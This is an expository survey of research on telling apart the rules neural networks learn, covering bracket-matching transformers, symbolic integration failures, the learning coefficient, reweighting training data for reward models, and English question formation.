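The method carries over easily to the list example, although recovering the weights is different from identifying the algorithm. A tester could train 20 networks on ascending lists and look for unsorted lists on which the networks disagree, without first thinking of any rules. But if all 20 learn the last-item rule, they will agree on [3, 9, 5] and the search will miss that list.

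### Revising the candidate during the search

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) used a program to propose the candidates. They studied recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and update an internal state vector after each one. Their candidates were finite automata, which also read one symbol at a time but have a fixed number of possible states. Engineers have long tested communication protocols against models of this kind, using input sequences chosen to produce different outputs from different states.

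The L* learning algorithm queries the network for its classifications of various strings and builds the smallest automaton that fits them. Grouping similar state vectors in the network gives a second automaton. The program then looks for a string on which the two automata disagree and runs the network on it. If the L* automaton is wrong, L* revises it; otherwise, the program splits a group of state vectors. Every counterexample is real because the network itself has classified the string.

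Weiss and colleagues applied this to networks with 100% accuracy on both training and test strings from simple languages. Some of the networks had not learned the intended language, and the search produced strings that they misclassified. However, the two automata can agree with each other and still differ from the network, and some searches grew past 30,000 states and had to stop early. A finite automaton can't track brackets nested to unlimited depth, so it could only approximate a network that did.

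### Searching for failures

Other searches look for wrong answers without comparing candidate algorithms. *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (Welleck, West and colleagues, 2022) tested a six-layer transformer that reads a formula and writes its integral. A program can check any answer by differentiating it. On three public test sets, at least one of the network's top ten answers was correct for 95.6% to 99.6% of problems.

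Small changes to the problems exposed many errors. The network could integrate $kx$ for every tested $k$ from 1 to 100, but its first answer was wrong for 45.5% of problems of the form $kx^{42}$. It integrated $26x^{42}$ correctly but gave $8x^{43}$ instead of $\tfrac{88}{43}x^{43}$ for $88x^{42}$. Its first answer was also wrong for 84.9% of sums of two powers of $x$ that it could integrate separately.

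A genetic algorithm called SAGGA searches for more failures. It makes random changes to starting formulas, scores the results and saves the best ones. It then groups the new formulas by similarity and picks high scorers from each group as the next starting set, so that the search doesn't keep producing versions of one failure. A formula scores zero if the network solves it. Otherwise the score depends on the aim of the search, and may favour short formulas or those close to a problem the network had solved.

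One search, which could change only the numbers in simple formulas, ran until it had found 1,000 failures. These fell into groups of similar formulas, so they count as far fewer than 1,000 independent results. For example, the network could integrate $2x^{42} + 21$ but not $2x^{42} + 22$, $2x^{42} + 28$ or $2x^{42} + 68$.

A few of the wrong answers also give clues to the network's procedure. The integral of −104 is −104x, but the network wrote $x^2 + 2x - (x+25)^2$, which simplifies to $-48x - 625$. For −136 it wrote $x^2 - x(x+130) + 2x$. Both answers contain squares that cancel out, which we would not expect from a network that simply wrote an $x$ after the constant. Welleck and colleagues conclude that the network either had not learned the simple rule or did not apply it consistently.

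Before treating such failures as evidence about an algorithm, researchers need to check whether the fault lies in the network or in the search that picks its final answer from many possible token sequences. Welleck and colleagues found that on one validation set, 91.6% of wrong first answers would have stayed wrong with a perfect search, because the network gave a wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one. Researchers also need to check that a right answer exists. SAGGA also found formulas containing $x^x$, whose integral has no expression in standard functions, so the network could not have succeeded.

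SAGGA rewards any wrong answer, whether or not a candidate algorithm predicts it. To use it to identify the learned algorithm, a tester could keep the mutation and grouping steps but score each formula by how much the candidates disagree on it.

### A check on a network of known function

Jane Street's *can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a puzzle network published by the trading firm. The right answer was known because the firm's staff had built the network by hand to compute MD5, a standard function that turns any text into 16 bytes. The network output 0 unless the result matched a stored value. Because almost every input gave 0, the final output was useless for telling candidate algorithms apart.

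A student named Alex guessed from the repeating layer sizes that the network computed a hash function. He fed it some text and compared the values in the second-to-last layer with the outputs of several common hash functions on the same text. Only MD5 matched. Ordinary text was enough to identify the function, because two unrelated functions would produce the same 16 bytes by chance only about once in $10^{38}$ tries.

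Unusual inputs then showed that this description was wrong for texts longer than 32 characters, where the values no longer matched MD5. Alex traced the error to a bug that Jane Street's staff had not known about. The first seven layers stored the length of the text incorrectly. A length of 384 bits should be stored as the bytes 128, 1, 0, 0, but the network stored 384, 0, 0, 0. This let him work out a modified version of MD5 that also matched the network on long inputs.

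## Bracket strings that separate counting from nesting

We can check both bracket rules with a running tally, $t(j) = o(j) - c(j)$, which is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets in the first $j$ characters. The equal-count rule requires only that the final tally be zero, while the nested rule also requires that the tally never fall below zero. The tally is 1, 2, 1, 0 for "(())" and −1, −2, −1, 0 for "))((". Li and colleagues withheld strings like "))((" from training and then tested their networks on them.

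### The strings and the networks

The training set had 100,000 nested strings and 100,000 with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Every string had an even number of brackets, from 2 to 40. To pick a length, the researchers in effect tossed 19 coins, doubled the number of heads and added 2, which gives an average length of 21. They discarded duplicates, which left few short strings because few distinct ones exist. For example, only two nested strings have four brackets.

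The 1,000 test strings are shuffles of equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, with any correctly nested ones discarded. Their lengths came from the same process as in training, so an unfamiliar length can't explain a network's answers.

The 270 transformers were small, with 53,000 to 153,000 parameters, and 90 each had one, two and three layers. The researchers also varied the number of attention heads and the strength (0, 0.001 or 0.01) of *weight decay*, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. They trained each combination 15 times, using five sets of random starting weights and three orders of the training strings. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kinds it had trained on.

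### How the networks answered

A network's score is the share of test strings it rejects, so a network using the equal-count rule would score 0% and one using the nested rule would score 100%. The distribution of the 270 scores had one peak near 0% and a smaller one near 90%.

| Layers | Networks scoring exactly 0% | Networks scoring at least 90% | General pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 of 90 | 0 | Equal-count, apart from a group that judged by the first symbol |
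| 2 | 0 of 90 | 15 | Mostly closer to the nested rule |
| 3 | 5 of 90 | 13 | Very varied; the largest group, of 20 networks, scored below 10% |

The equal-count rule describes its group of networks better than the nested rule describes the other group. The 66 networks that scored 0% accepted all 1,000 test strings. Only three networks rejected all of them, and a typical network in the upper peak accepted about one in ten. The networks in the upper peak may follow the nested rule imperfectly, or follow some other rule that usually gives the same answer.

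A network could also reject a string only because it is unfamiliar. Early in training, most of the networks tended to reject the withheld strings. Li and colleagues think this happened because the ill-formed training strings are much more varied than the nested ones. A tester could normally use control inputs to check whether unfamiliarity caused the rejections, but no string in this length range can serve as a full control. The withheld group contains every string on which the rules disagree, so any string on which they agree is of a kind the networks trained on.

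In networks that ended up with the nested rule, that rule often stabilized long after accuracy on ordinary strings had levelled off. The equal-count rule could stabilize at the same time as ordinary accuracy. If the researchers had stopped training when ordinary accuracy levelled off, they would probably have found fewer networks with the nested rule.

### Networks that judge by the first symbol

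Eighteen of the one-layer networks accepted a test string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it if it began with a closing one. They scored about 55%, close to the score expected from guessing, but they gave almost identical answers to individual strings, which guessing would not produce.

The 55% score follows from the make-up of the test set. Exactly half of the strings with ten opening and ten closing brackets begin with a closing bracket. Discarding the nested strings, which all begin with an opening bracket, raises that share to 55%.

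Li and colleagues found this group by comparing the networks' answers string by string. The score alone would not have identified it, because some two- and three-layer networks also scored around 55% at some point in training without basing their answers on the first symbol.

None of the 18 networks could have relied on the first symbol alone for ordinary strings. Every nested string begins with an opening bracket, but about half of the strings with unequal counts do too, so checking only the first symbol would classify only about 75% of the training strings correctly. To reach 99%, the networks must also have compared the counts.

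One rule fits the networks' answers to all the kinds of string: accept if the counts are equal and the first bracket is an opening one. This rule checks the tally only at the first and last positions, whereas the nested rule checks it at every position. It fits the training data perfectly and would be easy to overlook when listing candidates. Li and colleagues instead describe the networks as having a separate first-symbol procedure that dominates on the withheld strings. Both descriptions predict the same answers, so the test strings can't be used to tell which is right.

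Two strings of four brackets are enough to tell the three rules apart:

| String | Tally | Equal-count | Nested | First-symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "))((" | −1, −2, −1, 0 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| "())(" | 1, 0, −1, 0 | Accept | Reject | Accept |

Neither string alone distinguishes all three rules. The nested and first-symbol rules give the same answer for "))((", and the equal-count and first-symbol rules give the same answer for "())(".

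### A possible leftover from early training

All 18 first-symbol networks were among the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay. All 60 one-layer networks trained with weight decay learned the equal-count rule.

Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol check is left over from an earlier stage of training. Most of the one-layer networks seem to have gone through a stage of judging the withheld strings by their first symbol. On this account, a network first learns to check the first symbol, which helps with many training strings, and then learns to compare the counts, which makes the first-symbol check unnecessary. Weight decay shrinks weights that no longer help lower the loss, so the check disappears. Without weight decay it can survive, because it affects only strings that training never includes.

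The pattern across the 90 one-layer networks fits this account well, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers saved each network at only five points in training, so they could check its answers to individual strings only at those points.

### Layers, weight decay and chance

No one-layer network came close to the nested rule. A theoretical result by Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, suggests a reason. They write the rules in a formal language based on counting. The equal-count rule needs one level of counting, because it only compares the total numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nested rule, as they write it, needs a count inside a count:

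1. At each position, count the brackets so far and check whether there are more closing than opening ones.
2. Count the positions where that is true, and check that there are none.

Yang and colleagues prove that an idealised transformer with $k$ layers can recognise exactly the sets of strings that a formula with $k$ levels of counting can define. The nested rule can be written with two levels, so two layers are enough. This doesn't rule out one layer, since there might be another way to write the rule that uses only one level. The theorem concerns transformers that have no position vectors and handle strings of any length, whereas the bracket networks only had to handle up to 40 brackets.

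The two-layer networks favoured the nested rule most consistently, and the three-layer networks varied most, so adding layers did not steadily make the nested rule more likely. The number of attention heads made no significant difference.

The effect of weight decay also varied with depth. It led every one-layer network to the equal-count rule, but the two-layer networks with the strongest weight decay all scored above 50%, which put them closer to the nested rule. More generally, it made networks of the same design behave more alike, particularly the smaller ones.

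The score also depended heavily on chance. In the most extreme cases, changing only the random starting weights, or only the order of the training strings, shifted it by more than 90 percentage points.

Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. All of them scored above 60%, so none had learned the equal-count rule. An LSTM can easily keep a running tally in its internal state.

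### The local learning coefficient

Li and colleagues varied the networks and kept the training strings fixed. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) changed the training strings to influence which rule the networks would learn, but still left out every string on which the two rules disagree.

Their method uses the fact that two solutions with equal loss can differ in how precisely the weights have to be set. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduces a measure of this. The coefficient is higher when small random changes to a trained network's weights raise the loss more.

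More exactly, let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the trained network's. In the simplest case, for small $\epsilon$,

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. Halving the allowed error multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$, so a high coefficient means that few nearby settings remain as the tolerance gets stricter.

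Lau and colleagues illustrate this with two losses that each depend on two weights. For the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the settings within $\epsilon$ of the minimum form a disc with area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$ and halving $\epsilon$ halves the area. The loss $w_1^2 w_2^4$ is zero whenever either weight is zero, so a much larger area lies within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. Here $\lambda = 1/4$, so halving $\epsilon$ leaves about 84% of the area.

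The coefficient matters because of a result about Bayesian learning, which spreads probability over all possible weight settings according to how well they fit the data. A solution with many good settings around it collects more of that probability. If solutions A and B have the same loss on $n$ training examples, then, ignoring smaller terms,

$$\log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \approx (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\log n$$

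With 200,000 examples, a coefficient that is lower by 1 would favour a solution by about 200,000 to 1.

In practice, networks instead follow the gradient of the loss to a single setting of the weights, and Wang and Murfet acknowledge that they are only hypothesising that this process favours the same solutions. Lau and colleagues found some evidence for a related tendency when they trained an image classifier. Higher learning rates or smaller batches led to a lower coefficient and better test accuracy.

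### Choosing new training strings

A solution's coefficient depends on the training data, so changing the data could raise the coefficient more for one bracket rule than for the other. To find strings that would do this, Wang and Murfet measured *susceptibilities*. A susceptibility is roughly the rate at which a solution's coefficient would change if a string became slightly more common in training. They estimated it by sampling many weight settings close to a trained network and calculating how the string's loss varied with the average loss. This avoids retraining a network for every string.

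Let $\chi_x^N$ and $\chi_x^{EQ}$ be the susceptibilities of the nested and equal-count solutions to a string $x$. To favour the nested rule, the researchers wanted to lower its coefficient and raise the other. If the two sets of susceptibilities are uncorrelated and similar in size, the smallest change to the data that does this gives each string extra weight in proportion to

$$\chi_x^{EQ} - \chi_x^{N}$$

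Strings with a large positive difference should favour the nested rule, and strings with a large negative difference should favour the equal-count rule.

Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities for 1,024 training strings in 30 of Li and colleagues' networks. They then compared the three networks with the highest test scores, all about 91%, with the three lowest, which scored between 0% and 11%. Two kinds of string stood out:

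- An *almost nested* string is a nested string followed by two extra closing brackets, such as "(())))". More of these should raise the coefficient of the nested solution.
- An *almost equal* string has two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and its tally is below zero at least as much as above it. An example is "))((((". More of these should raise the coefficient of the equal-count solution.

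The susceptibilities only partly determined these descriptions. The strings with the largest differences in favour of the nested rule were well-formed and had no obvious pattern, so the researchers used ill-formed strings with differences nearly as large, which were easier to describe and generate.

Both rules reject both kinds of string because the numbers of opening and closing brackets are unequal, so adding these strings to the training set provides no direct information about which rule is correct. Wang and Murfet still needed the withheld strings at the start, because they used the networks' scores on them to tell which rule each network had learned.

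### Retraining the networks

For the first new dataset, they replaced 36,600 of the 100,000 ill-formed strings with two copies each of 18,300 almost nested strings. For the second, they removed well over half of the ill-formed strings and added four copies each of 19,000 almost equal strings. They trained 100 networks on each of the three datasets, using ten sets of starting weights and ten orders of the training strings. They then scored each network on the withheld strings by the nested rule.

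| Training set | Mean score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | Most networks followed the equal-count rule and some followed the nested rule |
| With almost nested strings | 0.004 | All 100 networks followed the equal-count rule |
| With almost equal strings | 0.497 | More networks followed the nested rule than before |

The mean of 0.497 doesn't imply that a typical network rejected half of the strings. It averages over networks that had learned different rules.

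The almost nested strings had the larger effect, even though the researchers added fewer of them. Wang and Murfet attribute this to how rare these strings are. Among 100,000 randomly generated strings, about 500 are almost nested, while about 3,700 are almost equal. Adding a rare kind of string changes the training data more than adding a more common kind.

These results are a reason for caution when inferring the learned rule from the training data. None of the three datasets contains a string like "))((", and the equal-count and nesting rules both classify every string in them correctly. Yet all 100 networks trained on one dataset learned the equal-count rule, while many trained on another learned the nesting rule.

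### The prediction that failed

Wang and Murfet also checked whether the new strings had changed the coefficients as intended. They estimated the coefficient for 15 of Li and colleagues' three-layer networks on all three datasets. As they had predicted, with the almost nested strings the coefficient rose substantially for networks that followed the nested rule and hardly changed for those that followed the equal-count rule.

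The coefficient fell for all the networks, and most for the nested ones, although the almost equal strings should have raised it for the equal-count networks. The difference between the two solutions still moved in favour of the nested rule, so retraining had the intended effect, but not through the mechanism the researchers had designed. They suggest that the calculation may have failed because it assumes a tiny change to the data, and theirs was large.

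The shapes of the strings may be another reason, though the experiment did not test this. An almost equal string has a negative tally at many positions, so a network that detects negative tallies has many chances to reject it. An almost nested string has a negative tally only at its last two positions. The almost equal strings may therefore have been easy for the nested solution, regardless of how they affected the equal-count solution.

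The retraining results are strong evidence that the mix of training strings affects which rule a network learns, but weaker evidence that susceptibilities can predict how. Both datasets moved the scores in the intended direction, but with only two possible directions, random guessing would get both right one time in four. Retraining on a dataset with just as many repeated strings, chosen at random from the ill-formed ones, would show how much of the shift comes from repetition alone.

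### From brackets to a reward model

Later work applied the same method to a larger model and a practical problem. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a *reward model*, a network that scores a chatbot's possible answers, starting from a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. Reward models often give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers. In the training data, this preference often leads to the same choice as a preference for better content.

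The RM-Bench benchmark separates the two preferences. In its "hard" pairs, the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the right one. In its "easy" pairs, the right answer has those features. Reweighting the training examples raised accuracy on the hard pairs from 42.4% to 56.6%, but lowered it on the easy pairs from 87.6% to 73.6%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the gap between easy and hard pairs shrank from about 45 percentage points to 17, as we would expect if the model relied less on style.

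These scores are a less independent test than the bracket scores because Wang and colleagues chose the new weights using the model's losses on the same groups of RM-Bench pairs. On a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points.

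## Sentences and prompts that break one rule and keep another

English questions involve a choice between rules, much like the choice between counting brackets and nesting them. English speakers turn "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" by moving the auxiliary verb "does" to the front. At least two rules would produce this question. The *first-auxiliary rule* moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, and the *main-auxiliary rule* moves the auxiliary of the main clause, wherever it appears.

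The two rules turn the sentence "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into different questions. The first auxiliary in the sentence is "doesn't", which is part of "who doesn't sing", the clause describing the unicorn. The main auxiliary is "does", because the main clause is "My unicorn does move". The first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The main-auxiliary rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", which is the correct English question.

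The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children learn the main-auxiliary rule even though they rarely hear questions that distinguish between the rules. He concluded that people are born with a preference for rules based on sentence structure. Other linguists dispute how rare such questions are. Researchers have since used the same kind of question to find out which rule a neural network learns.

### Which auxiliary recurrent networks move

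In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained recurrent networks on sentences from an artificial grammar with 75 words. A marker at the end of each sentence indicated whether to copy it or turn it into a question. The sentences to copy could have a clause like "who doesn't sing" after the subject, but the sentences to turn into questions never did, so both rules fit every training example.

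The test sentences had such a clause and a question marker. The copying examples are a partial control, because if a network copies these sentences correctly, their unfamiliarity alone can't explain its failures on the questions.

The researchers scored only the first word of each question, because most networks made unrelated mistakes later in the question, such as confusing similar words or stopping early. They left out sentences with two identical auxiliaries, which can't distinguish the rules. They also left out sentences with one singular and one plural auxiliary, since a network could choose between the two by matching the auxiliary to the subject.

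The table gives the median percentage, over 100 training runs, of test questions that began with the main auxiliary. GRUs and LSTMs are recurrent networks with extra mechanisms that control which information they retain. Content-based attention uses information about the words themselves to select which ones to draw on, while location-based attention selects them without it.

| Network | No attention | Location-based | Content-based |
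|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | Failed on ordinary sentences | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

Most networks almost always began their output with one of the two auxiliaries, so a score near zero means the network followed the first-auxiliary rule. Scores for the simple recurrent networks with content-based attention ranged from 17% to 90%, depending on the random choice of starting weights and order of training examples.

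McCoy and colleagues then checked whether the networks that moved the main auxiliary had a general preference for sentence structure. In a second task, the networks had to put sentences such as "My zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The verb should agree with "zebra" and become "swims", but a network that matches it to the nearest noun, "yaks", writes "swim". All the ordinary recurrent networks that learned this task matched the verb to the nearest noun, including the types that had preferred the main auxiliary in questions. The only type that used structure in both tasks processed each sentence along its correct grammatical tree. It scored 99% on questions and 94% on verbs, but 5% and 7% when the researchers gave it the wrong trees.

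The first word of a question is limited evidence of which rule a network learned. The tree-based network wrote 69% of the test questions perfectly, but all the other networks wrote almost none perfectly, even when they usually chose the right auxiliary. A correct first word can also come from a rule outside the list of candidates. For example, a network could move the first auxiliary that doesn't come directly after "who" or "that". This rule fits the training questions and gives "does" for the unicorn sentence without identifying the main clause. Testing the network on "My unicorn that the dogs do like does move" would reveal the rule, because it would move "do" instead of "does".

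### Training transformers for longer

Early studies of transformers found that they nearly always followed the first-auxiliary rule. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, attribute this partly to earlier researchers ending training when accuracy on ordinary sentences stopped improving. Murty and colleagues instead trained networks of 2 to 10 layers, ten of each depth, for 300,000 steps. At the best depth, average accuracy on the separating questions rose from under 40% at the usual stopping point to roughly 80–90%.

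Very shallow and very deep networks rarely learned the main-auxiliary rule. For this comparison, Murty and colleagues counted every run whose accuracy passed 80% at some point in training, which could include runs whose accuracy later fell.

### How the other training sentences affect the rule

The sentences that the network learns to copy can favour one rule over the other, even though the training questions can't. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) compares two kinds of these sentences. In a *centre-embedded* sentence, a clause interrupts the main clause, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". In a *right-branching* sentence, the extra clause comes at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait".

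They trained 50 six-layer transformers on each of three datasets, which had the same questions but different sentences to copy. All the networks reached 100% on ordinary test sentences. None of the 50 learned the main-auxiliary rule when the sentences to copy were all right-branching, or when there were none to copy. The networks strongly favoured the rule when the sentences were all centre-embedded.

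Qin and colleagues attribute the difference to what helps a network predict the next word. In a right-branching sentence, each verb comes soon after its subject, so nearby words are enough to predict whether the verb is singular or plural. In a centre-embedded sentence, a clause of varying length separates the subject from its verb, so tracking the sentence's structure becomes more useful. The network can then use the same structure when it forms questions.

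This fits a result from *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), which studied the effect of the training objective. According to Qin and colleagues' summary, transformers learned structural rules only when trained as language models, which meant predicting the words of the original sentences as well as the answers.

When the sentences to copy were a mixture of the two kinds, many networks never settled on a rule. Qin and colleagues saved each network every 2,000 steps and measured its instability as the average change in accuracy between saves:

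$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} |\mathrm{Acc}_t - \mathrm{Acc}_{t-1}|$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}_t$ is accuracy on the separating questions at save $t$, and $T$ is the set of saves. A network that alternated between 20% and 80% would have a value of 0.6. The stable networks all ended at 0% or 100%. An unstable network's apparent rule could depend on when training stopped, even though its accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed steady.

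The variety of the sentences also affected whether the networks learned the main-auxiliary rule. When the centre-embedded sentences had fewer than five grammatical structures, the networks applied the rule to those structures but not to new ones. A tester who used only familiar structures would wrongly conclude that these networks had learned the general rule. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the rule.

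Qin and colleagues describe this as a competition between rules. If one kind of sentence dominates the training data, the network soon settles on the rule it favours. If the kinds are mixed, the network doesn't settle quickly on either rule, and the outcome depends more on the random starting weights, the order of the examples and the length of training.

Later experiments with more training runs support this picture. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 80 networks in each setting. When 10% of the sentences that influence the rule were centre-embedded, some networks scored 0% and others 80–100%. When 90% were, most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%, while three-layer networks clustered around 70%. As with the bracket scores, an average near 70% could mean either that each network is inconsistent or that different networks follow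 different rules.

Li and colleagues, who ran the bracket experiments, also studied 79 question-forming transformers that differed essentially only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. All had perfect accuracy on ordinary sentences, but they split into groups, one for each rule. The figures in the paper imply that 53 of the 79 gave the main auxiliary an average probability above 50% on the separating questions. Attention patterns on ordinary sentences helped predict which networks did so.

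A different architecture can also favour the main-auxiliary rule without grammatical trees in the training data. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) gave networks a *stack*, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. This suits nested clauses, because the last clause to open is the first to close. One of these networks produced an average of 32% of the separating questions perfectly, whereas earlier networks typically scored 0%.

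### Prompts that already break a rule

The unicorn sentence is valid English, even though no training question resembled it. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) extended Reizinger and colleagues' experiment with strings such as "aabb" by using prompts that were already invalid. The prompt "bbaab" breaks that language's rule that no a may follow a b, but adding one more a would still give three of each letter, as its other rule requires. *Rule extrapolation* means completing such a prompt so that the finished string obeys the rule that can still be satisfied.

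The researchers used six artificial languages, each defined by two rules. They compared LSTMs, transformers, the newer xLSTM, and Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text so far. A fifth type, a simple linear model, could not learn the languages. The table gives the percentage of invalid prompts for which each network's completion followed the remaining rule. Chance is the score for choosing every token at random.

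| Rule still possible | Rule already broken | Chance | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of a's | Starts with b | 50 | 86 | 68 | 59 | 45 |
| Even number of a's | b's before a's | 50 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 7 |
| Equal a's and b's | a's before b's | 15 | 38 | 44 | 30 | 66 |
| Square brackets paired and nested | Round brackets paired and nested | 13 | 54 | 69 | 64 | 98 |
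| Equal a's, b's and c's | a's, then b's, then c's | 0.3 | 7 | 12 | 10 | 19 |
| Square brackets paired | Round brackets paired | 13 | 100 | 77 | 68 | 98 |

These figures are averages over five training runs. They are somewhat generous, because the researchers used the highest accuracy each network reached.

The transformer's low scores in the first two rows are weak evidence about how well it extrapolates rules, because even after valid prompts it produced an even number of a's only 39% of the time in the first language and 16% in the second. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because transformers struggle to tell whether a count is odd or even.

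For the third language, chance is too low a baseline. The test prompts were all 251 strings of eight a's and b's that can't begin a valid string. Of these, 69 already have four of each letter, so a network that always stopped immediately, as the linear model did, would score 27.5%. Mamba's 30% is barely higher, so it is weak evidence that Mamba kept counting after an invalid prompt. The transformer's 66% is much stronger evidence, although Reizinger and colleagues had found an average of only 43.7% over 20 transformers in their smaller experiment.

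The ranking also depends on how each token is chosen. The results in the table come from always choosing the most probable next token. When Mészáros and colleagues instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the LSTM appeared to do best.

They also gave 14 people three example strings from each of two languages and asked them to complete invalid prompts. People beat chance, but the LSTM did better on the first language and the transformer did better on the third. The study was too small to show how people generally approach the task.

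### Rules that nobody intended

Networks can also learn regularities that the researchers didn't include on purpose. Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, trained small transformers to copy a string and pad it to 70 characters. If every training string has 31 to 40 letters, the padding always has 30 to 39 characters, so "pad to 70" and "add 30 to 39 characters of padding" both fit the training data.

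A ten-letter string separates these rules because it needs 60 characters of padding to reach 70 characters. On short strings, the networks often stopped early, adding about as much padding as in the training examples. This happened more often later in training, so longer training doesn't always favour the intended rule.

### The simplest explanation that fits

Mészáros and colleagues also propose how an ideal learner should complete an invalid prompt. They adapt a method by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff that covers every computer program that could explain the data and gives shorter programs more weight.

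In their version, each explanation $p_i$ gives probabilities for the next token after every prompt, including prompts that never occur in the training data $D$. Let $K(p_i)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program for that explanation. The probability of the next token $x$ is then

$$P(x \mid \text{prompt}, D) \propto \sum_i 2^{-K(p_i)}\, p_i(D)\, p_i(x \mid \text{prompt})$$

An explanation has more weight if it is short and makes the training data probable. If two explanations fit the data equally well and one is 10 bits shorter, the shorter one has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times the weight, and more data of the same kind won't change that ratio. The weights depend on the training data and not on the prompt, so an explanation doesn't lose weight by giving an invalid prompt zero probability.

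No program can carry out this calculation exactly, because none can find $K$ in every case. Mészáros and colleagues offer it as an ideal, and argue only informally that it leads to rule extrapolation. As evidence that real networks also prefer simple rules, they followed a transformer as it learned the equal a's and b's language. The transformer first gave high probability to strings with the letters in the right order, and only later narrowed these down to strings that also had equal counts. They consider the order rule the simpler of the two.

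That shows which rule the transformer learned first, but not which completion of "bbaab" is simplest. "Add the missing letters" and "stop after an impossible prompt" are both short programs, and which is shorter could depend on the programming language. Similarly, Li and colleagues concluded that the simplest rule depends on the network's design and training settings, because weight decay had favoured different bracket rules at different depths.

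A learner that always prefers the shortest rule that fits its training data could fail on unfamiliar problems, because that rule may be wrong. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares models that reason in one long text with models that solve each subproblem separately. It finds that access to the whole text can make a wrong rule easier to describe than the intended one.

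### Can the completion of an invalid prompt be wrong?

One objection to these tests is that an invalid prompt has no correct completion. Every string that begins with "bbaab" breaks the order rule, and Reizinger and colleagues proved that training doesn't determine what should come next. On this view, the tests measure a tendency, and a network that doesn't extrapolate the other rule has made no error. Stopping immediately might be the best response, just as a calculator should report a malformed formula instead of guessing what the user meant.

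The objection is right about the word "error". Mészáros and colleagues write that they chose rule extrapolation because it seems rational, or at least desirable, and that they had no principled reason for calling it rational.

It doesn't apply to question formation, though, because the unicorn sentence has a correct question in English. The difference resembles a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke, which *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) applies to tests on unfamiliar inputs. Kripke invented an operation called "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only ever added smaller numbers, nobody can tell from their past answers which operation they were following, but if the task is addition, 5 is the wrong answer to 68 + 57. In contrast, no such description of the task determines what should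 follow "bbaab".

A tendency can still help identify the algorithm, as long as each candidate makes a definite prediction. "Equal numbers of a's and b's" does not, because it describes finished strings and not how to finish them. Both "a" and "aab" would make the counts equal after "bbaab". A tester would need more specific candidates, such as these:

| Candidate algorithm | Completion of "bbaab" |
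|---|---|
| Add only the missing letters | "a" |
| Stop after an impossible prompt | Nothing |
| Ignore everything before the latest run of a's | "b" |

The third candidate treats the prompt as "aab" and completes it to "aabb". Rule-extrapolation accuracy counts either stopping or writing "b" as a failure here, even though the two would indicate different algorithms.

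## Corrupting the model's own partial output

A prompt like "bbaab" gives a network an invalid beginning. A tester can also ask a valid question, change part of the network's answer while it is writing, and see how it continues. This works with any network that writes one token at a time. If the question is $x$ and the network has written $y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}$, the next token is

$$y_i = f(x,\ i,\ y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

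The network's prediction of the next token can depend on the question, the position $i$ and the earlier output. In an uncorrupted answer, all three usually imply the same token, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them the network relies on. Changing a token the network has already written, or the position vector attached to it, makes them imply different tokens.

### Adding one to a binary number

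Zhang and colleagues used this method on their small transformers that add one to a binary number. They write numbers with the tokens 01 for the leading 1, X1 for any other 1, and X0 for a 0. Eleven, which is 1011 in binary, is 01 X0 X1 X1 in the *natural* order and X1 X1 X0 01 in the *reverse* order, which starts with the lowest digit. Each network learned only one of the orders.

Adding one turns the run of 1s at the low end into 0s, turns the next 0 into a 1, and leaves the higher digits unchanged. Twelve is therefore 01 X1 X0 X0 in the natural order and X0 X0 X1 01 in the reverse order. A natural-order network starts by copying digits and must determine where to stop, while a reverse-order network starts with the flipped digits and must determine where to begin copying.

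Each network had a two-layer encoder that read the question and a two-layer decoder that wrote the answer. The largest training set contained the numbers from 1 to 131,072. The researchers added random amounts of padding so the digits would appear at many positions.

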